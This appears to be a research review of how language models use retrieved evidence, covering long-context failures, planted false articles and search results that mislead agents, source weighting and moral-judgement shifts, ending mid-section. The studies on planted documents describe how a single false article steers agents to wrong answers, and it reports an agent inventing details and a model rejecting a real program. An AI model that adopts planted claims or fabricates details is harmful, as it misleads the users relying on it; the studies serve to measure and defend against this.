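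A language model's context has one advantage over Otto's notebook, because the model processes the whole context when it answers. The address and the demolition can therefore affect the same answer even if they are pages apart. The weights are like Waldo's notebook. If the donor supplies the trial report, the context contains the new result, but the weights still reflect the old studies because reading the report does not change them.

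According to the reply, updating need not be automatic. Waldo's notebook could hold beliefs if he went through it and corrected every affected entry, though the reply expresses doubt that anyone does this. A model can do something similar by writing out what the trial implies for the cost of each death prevented and for the choice between programmes. Those corrections last only while the text is in its context, so if the donor starts a new conversation without the report, the model will work from the old studies again.

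## Why do models fail to use information they have retrieved?

A model with the trial report in its context may still recommend a programme as if the trial had never taken place, even when the report is true and the model accepts it. It may overlook the key passage, stop reading too soon, take a figure from the wrong place, copy it incorrectly, or fail to combine it with other facts. The newest models overlook far fewer passages than older ones did, but capable models still make the other mistakes.

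### From one fact to ten

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch-Slice*, write a model's accuracy as the product of two probabilities:

*P(correct) = P(retrieved) × P(used | retrieved)*

P(retrieved) is the chance that the search returns a passage with enough evidence to answer the question. P(used | retrieved) is the chance that the model uses that evidence correctly. If the search succeeds 90% of the time and the model correctly uses the retrieved evidence 60% of the time, it will answer 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, of questions correctly. A perfect search would raise this only to 60%, while perfect use of the existing search results would raise it to 90%. This product leaves out answers that a model gets right from its weights or by guessing, so a fair test must also measure how well the model answers the same questions without any evidence.

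A factual question may need only one fact, such as how many deaths the tablets prevent. The donor's question needs many, including what each programme costs, how many deaths it prevents, whether it has enough staff, and whether the families already have clean water. Suppose ten such facts are in the context and the model uses each one correctly nine times in ten. If the failures are independent, it will use all ten correctly only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the search also finds each fact only nine times in ten, that drops to about 12%. Even with all ten facts in the context, the model would have to use each one correctly about 99% of the time to use them all correctly 90% of the time.

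The 35% figure assumes that failures are independent, and they may not be. A model that skips a document loses every fact in it, and when failures cluster like this, the chance of using all ten facts is higher than 35%. A missed fact may also leave the verdict unchanged, for example if it only strengthens the case for the programme the model already favours, so the chance of a correct verdict could be higher than the chance of a fully informed one. But a recommendation based on nine of the facts looks much like one based on all ten, and the donor has no answer key to check it against.

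### Overlooking the passage

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, asked five open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters the same questions under four conditions. The models had either no evidence, a long text that contained the evidence, a few passages chosen by a search program, or only the passages they needed. To exclude what a model could answer unaided, Xia calculated how much of the possible gain it achieved:

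*R = (S_text − S_none) / (S_needed − S_none)*

Each S is the model's score under one condition. A model that scores 20% with no evidence, 80% with only the needed passages and 50% with the long text has achieved half of the possible gain.

On artificial questions, Qwen3-14B achieved 98% of the gain with a text of 4,000 tokens, 62% with 8,000, 30% with 16,000 and 15% with 32,000. In the longest texts, it used none of the evidence in the first 80% of the text and made full use of evidence in the last 10%. When a search program picked out the passages, the model achieved almost all of the gain at every length.

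These results may come from a software fault rather than a severe failure to read long texts. The last three each correspond to about 5,000 tokens (62% of 8,000, 30% of 16,000 and 15% of 32,000). A fault that passed only the last 5,000 tokens to the model would produce the same pattern. Xia set the software to accept 32,768 tokens, so this should not have happened, but the close match makes the experiment weak evidence about the model.

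*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,452 questions about charts, tables and mixed pages in real PDF documents. Each model received the pages it needed, the whole document, or three pages chosen by a search program. Models processed longer documents in batches, then combined their findings.

| Model | Needed pages only | Whole document | Three pages from search |
|---|---|---|---|
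| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 56.0% | 59.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 73.9% | 53.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0% | 72.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2% | 78.9% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 79.1% | 74.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24 points lower when it had to find the right pages in the whole document, while GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models scored only 2 to 5 points lower. Muse Glimmer, which is also recent but much smaller, scored 21 points lower. The drops on long documents are probably larger than these averages, because the averages include chart questions about single pages, where there was nothing to search.

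The best model was less than 82% accurate even when given exactly the right pages. Adding human transcriptions of the tables to those pages raised accuracy on table questions by 13 to 14 points, so some of the remaining errors came from misreading the page images. A donor's assistant might find the right table in a trial report and still misread it.

One way to keep a model from overlooking evidence is to extract it first. Lu and colleagues trained a small component to predict where the evidence starts and ends in each retrieved document. A program copies those stretches word for word, and the main model reads only the copies. This raised the average accuracy of an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B from 19.1% to 33.0% over six sets of questions. Two of the sets had supplied training data for the component, but accuracy rose about as much on the other four, from 20.7% to 33.6%.

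Extraction can also discard what the model needs. Lu and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a simplified case in which one of *N* passages holds the evidence, the reader can take in only *T* of them, and the extractor picks the right passage with probability *q*. Extraction helps if *q* is greater than *T/N*. A reader that can take in 5 of 20 passages will see the evidence 25% of the time, so an extractor that is right 60% of the time is a large improvement. If there are only 6 passages, the same reader will see the evidence 83% of the time and do better without the extractor.

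The results of Sourati and colleagues fit this rule. The Gemini models and Muse Glimmer did better with three selected pages than with everything, but GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models did worse. A strong model with room for the whole trial report should therefore probably read all of it. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes a more flexible form of extraction. The model searches the files for names or quantities, reads a small window around each match, and can search again with synonyms.

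### Stopping early

A model that chooses what to read may stop before it has seen enough. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents, which are models that work through repeated tool calls, on 15 office tasks such as compiling an exam timetable from course pages and emails. The instructions stayed the same while the records the agents had to search grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of the tasks at 8,000 tokens and 14.7% at 256,000. GPT-5.2's completion rate fell from 72.0% to 21.3%.

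Some of this drop comes from having more facts to get right. An agent failed a task if it made any error in the final result, and larger records could contain more exams to enter. An agent that handles each exam correctly 99% of the time would complete about 90% of timetables with ten exams, but only 37% of those with a hundred. The largest records also exceeded the 200,000 tokens that Claude could hold at once.

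But the agents also explored too little. Once the records passed 96,000 tokens, most agents' number of tool calls stopped rising as the records grew. In one case, an agent had to list all the products in an online shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 products, found that none qualified, and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) reports that in logs of agents at work, the agents never requested the next part of a long response after a tool cut it off.

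Zeng and colleagues tested several remedies with records of 128,000 tokens. In the table, "notes" means the agent could save information in files and reread it. "Space updates" means the software showed the agent how much of its context was left after each tool call. "Program" means the agent could write code that made the tool calls and returned only the final result.

| Model | No aid | Notes | Space updates | Program |
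|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.7% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.3% | 30.7% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 44.0% | 41.3% | 49.3% |

Programs helped all three models in the table and also raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 34.0% to 40.0%. A program can fetch every page of even a long catalogue and pass on only the products that qualify. Notes helped the two stronger models and slightly hurt DeepSeek. Each percentage covers only 75 runs, so GPT-5.2's gain from notes is four runs.

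### Using the wrong source and changing the value

A model can read the right passage and still take the wrong item from it. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave four small models passages that contained the text of the correct answer. When asked who directed *Schindler's List*, a model with 3 billion parameters answered "Liam Neeson", the film's star. Wrong names of this kind made up 8% of that model's failures. In 73% of its failures, the answer had no meaningful overlap with the passage.

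On questions the models could not answer unaided, accuracy rose from zero for the smallest model (360 million parameters) to 14.6% for the largest (7 billion). Ignoring differences in format would raise the largest model's score to about 21%. The test probably understates the models' ability, because Pandey chose passages by searching for the answer's text. A passage can mention Denmark without saying that the Jutland Peninsula is there, and a model would be right to refuse to answer from such a passage.

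Larger models make a subtler version of this mistake. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) had agents run a chemistry simulator and answer 158 multiple-choice questions about the results. The simulator wrote its results in a report. Agents could also have it write chosen quantities to a separate file, with the same values given to more digits.

The agents usually answered correctly when the software pasted the report into their context and the report contained the right value. When the software gave them a table of contents and let them choose which sections to open, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42 to 60% of runs, usually answering from their own files instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left it unopened in about 10% of runs.

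Answering from their own files led the GPT models to change values. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's file gave 2.75065. The agent cut off the last two digits and chose 2.750, a wrong option. When cutting off digits would lead to a wrong option, GPT-5.2 chose that option in 26 of 35 cases, GPT-5.4 in 15 of 31, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35.

To check that the way of delivering the report caused the loss, Zhang and colleagues paused 131 GPT-5.2 runs just after a successful simulation. From that point, they continued each run three times with the report pasted in and three times with its table of contents. GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% of the questions correctly with the pasted report and 61.8% with the table of contents.

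The most effective remedy was to tell the agents that the report was authoritative and that they should read the relevant section before answering. They then almost always opened the report, and when they saw the correct value they answered correctly about 99% of the time. Overall accuracy rose from 73.4% to 81.6% for GPT-5.4, from 63.3% to 66.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 53.8% to 61.7% for GPT-5.1. An instruction to round correctly, which asked the agents to take more care with the figure they already had instead of telling them where to find a reliable one, barely helped GPT-5.1 and made GPT-5.2 slightly worse.

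Distortions can be larger than a missing digit. In one of the office tasks, a model correctly found that a machine's vibration reading was 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. The donor's model could make a similar error if it summarized the trial and then worked only from its summary. It would be sensible to have the model note where each figure appears in the report, then reopen the report to check the figures before it recommends a programme.

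### Failing to combine several passages

Many questions need facts from more than one passage. Xia tested three models on 500 such questions and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely its words matched the correct answer. The models scored 0.74 to 0.78 when given only the needed passages, but 0.54 to 0.56 when those passages were mixed into a longer text.

Xia automatically labelled most of the failures with the longer text as integration failures. The models failed to combine the evidence on 27 to 43% of the questions, failed to locate it on 1 to 10%, and selected the wrong passages on 4 to 9%. These labels often differed from human judgements, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Xia also turned off Qwen3's written reasoning, which probably made it harder for the model to combine facts.

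With three passages chosen by a search program, the scores fell further, to between 0.38 and 0.40. The program searched for the question's words, which works badly when the question doesn't name the person or thing that links two facts. Someone who asks where a film's director was born needs the director's biography, but a search for the film may not find it. Retrieving 16 passages with a search based on meaning raised the scores to about 0.47 or 0.48.

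A natural remedy is to split the question so that the model first finds the director's name and then searches for the birthplace. *PARSER* (2026) prompts the model to rephrase a failed query or break it into smaller parts before concluding that the information is unavailable. In the earlier two-hop tests, models that had performed at chance usually answered correctly when they wrote out the steps.

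Splitting work among several agents can make a model less successful. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.0% of the office tasks with records of 128,000 tokens, but only 26.7% in a framework that encouraged it to hand parts of a task to other agents. On some tasks, it didn't give those agents the tools they needed to find the information, then had to do the work itself with less room in its context, and invented some of the details. If the donor's model splits its question into costs, staffing and trial results, each agent needs access to the documents for its part, and the model still has to combine the results.

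### When a model may use only its context

Retrieval can also make a model worse at questions it could already answer. In *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on questions about well-known subjects. The prompt told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". The model was right in 77.6% of 147 runs with accurate retrieved passages, and in 83.7%, or nine more runs, without passages. When the passages were true but irrelevant, it declined to answer every time. The 147 runs repeated only 37 distinct questions, so the six-point difference is uncertain.

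The model scored zero because the instruction did not allow it to use what it knew, even though it knew many of the answers. The same thing happened less often with the accurate passages, when the search missed the relevant fact. For example, when asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" closed-book but "Not enough information" with the passages.

Fasolino changed two things between the main conditions, because the closed-book prompt removed the passages and also told the model to answer from its own knowledge. Pandey ran a fairer test on a different model, Qwen2.5-3B, by keeping the passages and changing only the instruction. The model answered 19.5% of 200 questions correctly with no passages and 12.0% when told to answer from retrieved ones. Telling it to use the passages only if they helped raised accuracy from 12.0% to just 12.5%. Retrieved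 passages can therefore reduce a small model's accuracy even when the instruction lets it ignore unhelpful ones.

Pandey also found that adding passages containing the answer caused the models to get some questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this happened on 42% of those questions. Some of these errors may be artefacts of the scoring, which accepted only exact matches and so rejected correct answers in longer sentences.

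An instruction to use only the context makes answers easier to trace to their sources. But suppose a charity's chatbot has this instruction, and when the donor asks it a question, its search returns the tablet trial and nothing about the nurses. A model following the instruction couldn't compare the two programmes, even though its weights contain the older nursing studies. If the charity let the model use both the context and its memory, and had it say where each figure came from, the model could recommend the nurses and warn the donor that the nursing figure came from memory.

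## What happens when the sources are wrong?

A model that uses every retrieved document correctly will still give a wrong answer if the documents are wrong. A retrieved claim is informative only to the extent that its source is reliable and the model gives it the right weight. In recent tests, one false document was often enough to mislead capable models, even when they could have found true documents that contradicted it.

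### What agreement between sources is worth

Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a source which gets such claims right 80% of the time reports that it is true. The odds become 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, so the claim is now 80% likely to be true. If three such sources agree and their errors are independent, the odds multiply:

*4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 64/65 ≈ 98.5%*

If two of the sources copied the third without checking, they would have agreed with it whether it was right or wrong. Their reports therefore add no evidence, and the probability stays at 80%.

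Many real cases fall in between. Suppose that three news articles describe the same study. The study has a 90% chance of being right, and each article independently has a one in eight chance of reporting the finding backwards, so each article has an 80% chance of being right. When all three agree, their claim is about 90% likely to be true. More articles about the study can't raise the probability above 90%, because the study itself may be wrong.

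Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether four commercial models can make this adjustment. Each prompt gave three reports from each of two sources and stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly errors from the same source were correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly this weight. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated them as worth 2.64 reports, and GPT-6 Luna as worth only 0.67. When the three reports were pure copies, Haiku treated them as worth 2.91 reports instead of one. Opus and Sol could reason before answering and the other two ran without reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

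Even Opus would usually have to guess how errors on different web pages are related, because the pages rarely contain that information. The problem also affects groups of AI agents. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that three agents that share a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent evidence than their three separate messages suggest.

### One false article among thousands

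Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, measured how a single false article affects a model that can search freely. They had GPT-5 invent four worlds, with their own laws, companies and events, described in 15,476 articles on 77 websites. They then removed any question that GPT-5 could answer at least half the time without searching, which left 587. Six models answered each question ten times with ordinary search, and ten times with one false article at the top of the first set of results.

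One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent study, and called the correct figure a common mistake.

| Model | Correct with ordinary search | Correct with the false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
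| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The true articles remained available, and the models could keep searching and reading for up to 100 rounds, but they did little extra searching. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls with the false article, compared with 6.45 without it. The models' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article, and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

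People did much better with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one of the worlds, they were right 98% of the time without the false article and 93% with it. Shah and Ozgur offer this only as a check that the questions were answerable. Participants saw each question both with and without the false article, so some may have remembered an earlier answer. But the gap between people and models is too large for memory to explain much of it, and people and models had both received a warning that some articles might be false.

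All six models came from OpenAI and dated from 2025 or earlier. Two of them failed almost every question even without the false article, so the study could not measure its effect on them. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models rely too heavily on the top result, but they did not test the false article in other positions. Later studies give their idea little support. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a misleading document's search rank had limited influence on whether research agents adopted its conclusion. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of rank in tests on Gemini 3 Flash.

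### Tests of newer models

Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were just as easy to mislead in *DRNOISE* (2026). Each of its 100 tasks required an agent to work out an answer from several records. In one, the agent had to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records led to the right supplier, but no document named it as the answer. The researchers then added one short, ordinary-looking trade review that named a different supplier.

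| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Share of correct answers that switched to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record in every task. But with the false document present, it searched an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1 and found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers gave it all the records at the start, it answered all 100 tasks correctly without the false document and 91 with it. This suggests that it could usually recognize the false answer but often stopped searching before it had enough evidence. However, in two of three runs that the researchers examined closely, it gave the false answer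 after retrieving records that contradicted it, so stopping early was not the only cause of its wrong answers.

The false document also had an advantage in these tasks, because it was the only source that stated an answer outright. In a single run, GPT-5.4 got 12 tasks right with the false document present. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, the model got 63 right.

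Most models resisted false information better in Chen and colleagues' study, which planted false recommendations among real search results. The researchers asked 13 models 44 questions about products and services in health, finance, law and consumer technology. Gemini 3 Flash recommended what the planted pages promoted in 31.4% of cases, GPT-5.4 mini in 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Many of these questions concerned familiar subjects, so the models could compare the planted pages with what they had learned in training. On a less familiar subject, add-ons for a new AI agent program called OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini recommended a fabricated add-on in all ten cases.

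Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, found a similar contrast when they returned only false documents to a model's searches. GPT-5 mini still answered 60% of one set of questions correctly, because many of the answers were common knowledge. On a set that it could hardly answer without search, its accuracy fell almost to zero. Retrieval is most useful for facts that a model lacks, such as the result of the tablet trial, but the model's weights also give it the least protection against a false source on those facts.

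### Which sources a model believes

When two documents conflict, it makes sense to ask who wrote them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied how the named source affects a model's choice between them. They gave 13 open models, all now old, two tables with different values for a fact about an invented person, building or organization. The values were equally plausible, and each table named an invented source. Eleven of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

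Repetition could overturn this order. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's, although no second source had confirmed it. When the researchers instead named two users above a single copy of the table, the models still favoured the government's. The models responded more to repeated text than to additional sources, which is nearly the reverse of what the source-agreement calculation requires.

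Chen and colleagues found a different pattern in Gemini 3 Flash. Repeating one planted source made little difference, but adding planted sources that seemed separate raised the rate at which the model followed the false recommendation from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Giving more weight to separate sources is sensible if they are independent, but one party had planted all of these. Schuster and colleagues' models were mostly smaller and had to answer without reasoning, which may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues found that misleading documents after the first had little additional influence, so the pattern may not hold for every agent.

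Models also differ in how much they respond to signs that a source is unreliable. Rousseau and colleagues gave 12 search systems documents with true content but the web addresses and style of disreputable sites. Search-R1, a small model trained for search, answered 78 to 80% of questions correctly whether the sites looked reputable or not, and declined to answer no more often when they looked disreputable. GPT-5 mini, at its lowest reasoning setting, declined 22.5% of the time when the sites looked disreputable, up from 14.0%. Ignoring the signs did no harm in this test because the content was true, but Search-R1 would probably ignore them on a false page too. In *DRNOISE*, attributing the false claim to an anonymous forum post raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 35%, still far below its accuracy without the claim.

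### What chat assistants cite

The damage false documents do in practice depends on how often assistants use them. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. Of the sources with a credibility rating, 71 to 86% were credible, depending on the assistant, only 0.7 to 2.3% were clearly not credible, and the rest fell in between.

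A low percentage of bad sources can still affect many answers. GPT-5 cited an average of 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included disinformation. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them linked to Russian propaganda outlets. Vykopal and colleagues chose subjects that attract misinformation, so everyday questions probably turn up fewer such sources. However, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that Google's AI summaries cited more credible websites than the ordinary first-page results beside them, at least among sites with ratings.

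An assistant may cite a reputable website for a claim that the cited page does not support. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites a study that judged about 11% of 98,020 claims to be insufficiently supported. It also cites an audit in which about 16% of the pages a detector classified were labelled AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but if several of these pages restate the same original text, their agreement is little evidence that it is right. Different assistants may also depend on the same websites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that some sites received a large share of the citations by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A user who checks one assistant against another may therefore get less independent confirmation than it seems.

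### Errors that nobody planted

People plant falsehoods to deceive readers, but text can also mislead without anyone intending it to. It may contain an honest error, such as a misplaced decimal point in a trial report, which a careful reader can often catch by comparing the report with the data. It may also be outdated, though it was accurate when it was written. If fifty pages recommend the water tablets because of the small studies and one reports the new trial, a model that counts pages will favour the old answer.

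A current, accurate document can still mislead a model if it answers a slightly different question, as some of the news that worsened forecasts did. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added factual documents of this kind to the collections that search agents used, and accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by up to 17.3.

A record can be one-sided even when every document in it is accurate and relevant, because some people's knowledge is missing. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the nurses visit 1,000 families and 300 of them find the visits humiliating. One in five of the satisfied families leaves a written comment, but only one in fifty of the unhappy families does, because many of them cannot write or fear losing other help. The record then holds 140 favourable comments and 6 unfavourable ones, so a model that read all of it would estimate that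 about 4% of families were unhappy, when the true figure is 30%.

Checking the comments for errors or copying would not reveal the problem, because every comment is honest and nobody copied anyone. If the model knew how often each kind of family wrote, it could correct the percentage. But six comments might not cover all the reasons 300 families had, and a fully informed judge would know them all. One-sided records therefore cause the most trouble for questions of value. One good trial can settle how many deaths the tablets prevent, whoever writes it up, but the ministry's report on the nurses is a poor substitute for the accounts of families who disliked the visits.

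A preference for official sources can make the imbalance worse. Schuster and colleagues regard trust in institutions as generally good, but point out that institutions tend to reproduce wider inequalities, such as those of race and gender. They argue that marginalized people can be more credible on those subjects than the official view that drowns them out. Some gaps have more ordinary causes. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* notes that publishers who restrict Google's use of their pages may be missing from its citations. A model could find those publishers' articles elsewhere, but it can't find comments that nobody wrote. Someone would have to ask the families and, as with an ideal adviser, decide whose experiences were relevant.

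### Remedies and what they leave out

The simplest remedy is to require a second source before accepting a claim. This would have blocked Shah and Ozgur's false articles, since nothing else in the invented worlds supported them. It would not stop someone who planted several pages. It would also make the model reject the tablet trial on the day it appeared, because a new finding often has only one source.

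Telling a model to count each source only once can also make it discard real evidence. Shao and colleagues instructed their models to use only the earliest of each source's three reports. When the reports' errors were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their estimates became less accurate because they ignored four useful reports out of six. Haiku's estimates also got worse in that case but improved when the reports were copies.

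Schuster and colleagues told models that repetition should not influence their choice, which helped but usually not enough. Further training worked better. Combining it with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition on Gemma 3 4B by up to 79%, while the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preference between sources.

Tracing a claim to its origin helps when sources copy each other or when the records don't support a summary. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 28%. Two versions of an instruction to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 64% and 67%. But the researchers wrote those instructions knowing what kind of false document the model would meet, so the gains may be smaller against other falsehoods. Tracing also takes more searches, and it fails when the original records are unpublished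 or behind a paywall. A strict rule to accept only claims backed by a record would discard a mother's account of the nurses' visits, even though her account is itself the original source.

An organization can instead restrict searches to a curated collection. The audits of chat assistants didn't test this directly, but they give some idea of the trade-off. Perplexity had the highest share of credible sources, 86%, and cited 754 different websites, while GPT-5 had the lowest share, 71%, and cited 2,425. Perplexity's range was narrower partly because it cited only 6 sources per conversation, compared with GPT-5's 20. Three of the four assistants had their lowest share of credible sources on local claims, so a strict collection would probably exclude the most sources on those claims. A donor's assistant limited to medical journals would find the tablet trial but miss a local news story about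 the nurses quitting.

Finally, a model can abstain when the evidence is too weak or conflicting, but many models rarely do. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" and named no sources, eight of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 10%, although nothing in the prompt favoured either value. False documents are also harder to reject than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR, another small search system that Rousseau and colleagues tested, declined to answer 38.0% of the time when every document was irrelevant but only 15.2% of the time when every document was false.

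A model can also be too cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the planted recommendations never misled, also rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases with no planted pages, although the program was real. Chen and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned models to examine their sources. With the warning, Gemini 3 Flash followed the planted recommendation in 24.6% of cases, down from 31.4%, and MiniMax M2.7 did so in 6.1%, down from 17.4%.

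Abstaining may not help the donor, who still has to decide where the money goes. The model could instead say how likely the trial report is to be right and use that probability to estimate how many deaths the tablets would prevent. If the report is right, they prevent 1 death per 1,000 children. If it is wrong, we can assume the old estimate of 6 still holds. If the report has a probability *p* of being right, the expected number of deaths prevented per 1,000 children is 6 − 5*p*, which is lower than the nurses' 4 whenever *p* is above 40%. A donor who is 80% sure of the report should expect the tablets to prevent 2 deaths per 1,000 children, and can choose the nurses without waiting for a second trial.

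## Do supplied facts change a model's moral judgements in the right way?

Supplied facts change models' moral judgements, but so does text that should make no difference. In experiments, most models became more willing to break a moral rule when researchers gave them a reason to. Models also changed their verdicts after reading a story about a foul smell, or when researchers reworded the dilemma.

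A well-informed judge's verdict should respond to added facts that are morally relevant and not to ones that are irrelevant. For a donor who wants to save as many children as possible, the tablet trial is relevant and should switch the recommendation to the nurses, but news that the tablets now come in blue packets should not change the recommendation.

A relevant fact need not reverse the verdict. If the trial had found that the tablets prevent 5 deaths per 1,000 children, the case for them would be weaker, but they would still prevent more deaths than the nurses, who prevent 4. Many studies therefore measure how likely a model is to give each verdict as well as which verdict it gives. They also need to test both parts of the standard, because a model could respond to the trial only because it changes its mind after reading anything, or ignore the packets only because it never changes its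 mind.

### Exceptions to rules

Early work on relevant facts used rules that people usually obey but sometimes break. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) collected 148 short cases about cutting in line, damaging a neighbour's property and jumping noisily into a pool. They varied who would gain, who would lose, and whether breaking the rule would defeat its purpose. People in the United States judged the cases. For example, 88% would let a diabetic customer who urgently needed sugar go to the front of the line, but only 5% would do the same for a traveller whose flight left in three hours.

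Most people allowed the exception in 58 of the 148 cases. The answers of InstructGPT, a leading model at the time, matched the majority's in 64% of cases, but always upholding the rule would have matched them in 61%. The published error rates imply that InstructGPT allowed only about 6 of the 58 exceptions. In 79% of its explanations, it quoted the rule and didn't mention the special circumstances, although they were in the prompt.

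Jin and colleagues then had the model answer questions about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose before it gave a verdict. Accuracy rose only to 66%. The model recognized more of the exceptions, about 24 of 58, but it also accepted more bad reasons for breaking a rule, wrongly allowing about 17 of the other 90 cases, up from about one.

### Finding the missing fact

Users often leave out the fact that matters most, so Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained a system to ask for it. They counted a question as relevant if its possible answers would lead to different verdicts. If someone says they offered a cup of coffee, asking who they offered it to is relevant because the answer might be a toddler, while asking when they offered it probably isn't.

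The system learned from Delphi, an earlier model that rated short descriptions of acts as bad, OK or good. For each question, another model invented one answer that should strengthen the usual verdict and one that should weaken it. The system's reward was the distance between Delphi's two responses:

*r = JSD(P_w, P_s)*

P_w and P_s are the probabilities Delphi gave the three ratings after the weakening answer and the strengthening answer, respectively. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more.

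With this training, 25% of the invented answers reversed Delphi's verdict, compared with 21% without it. A simpler method, which wrote many questions and kept the one with the largest divergence, reached 33%. But human raters preferred the trained system's questions. For 44% of them, raters could think of both an answer that would support their own verdict and one that would reverse it, compared with 35% for the simpler method. So the questions most likely to change Delphi's verdict were not the ones most likely to change a person's, and some probably exploited Delphi's mistakes.

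### Context and newer models

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which obeying a moral rule has a cost. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers changed the dilemmas in three ways:

- They stated the benefit of breaking the rule, for instance that it would prevent greater loss of life.
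- They described the victims' distress vividly, with details such as "terrified screams".
- They made the victims members of the decision-maker's family.

Each model answered each version 60 times, with the question's wording and the order of the options varied. The effect of a change was the difference between two probabilities:

*shift = p(break the rule | changed version) − p(break the rule | original)*

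Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. On average, stating the benefit had the largest effect on the models and making the victims family members had the smallest. The order was reversed in a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. They shifted by 12.2 points for family, 10.5 for distress and 8.3 for stated benefits.

A model that agrees with people about the original dilemmas may still respond to new facts differently than people do. GPT-4o mini matched people's verdicts on 65% of the original dilemmas, while OpenHermes, an older model with 7 billion parameters, matched them on only 35%. But when the researchers added distress to the dilemmas, the pattern of OpenHermes's shifts across dilemmas was closer to people's, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 20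 dilemmas.

Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no control for irrelevant changes. Some of the 5 to 15 points could therefore be a response to added text regardless of its content.

### Picnics and foul smells

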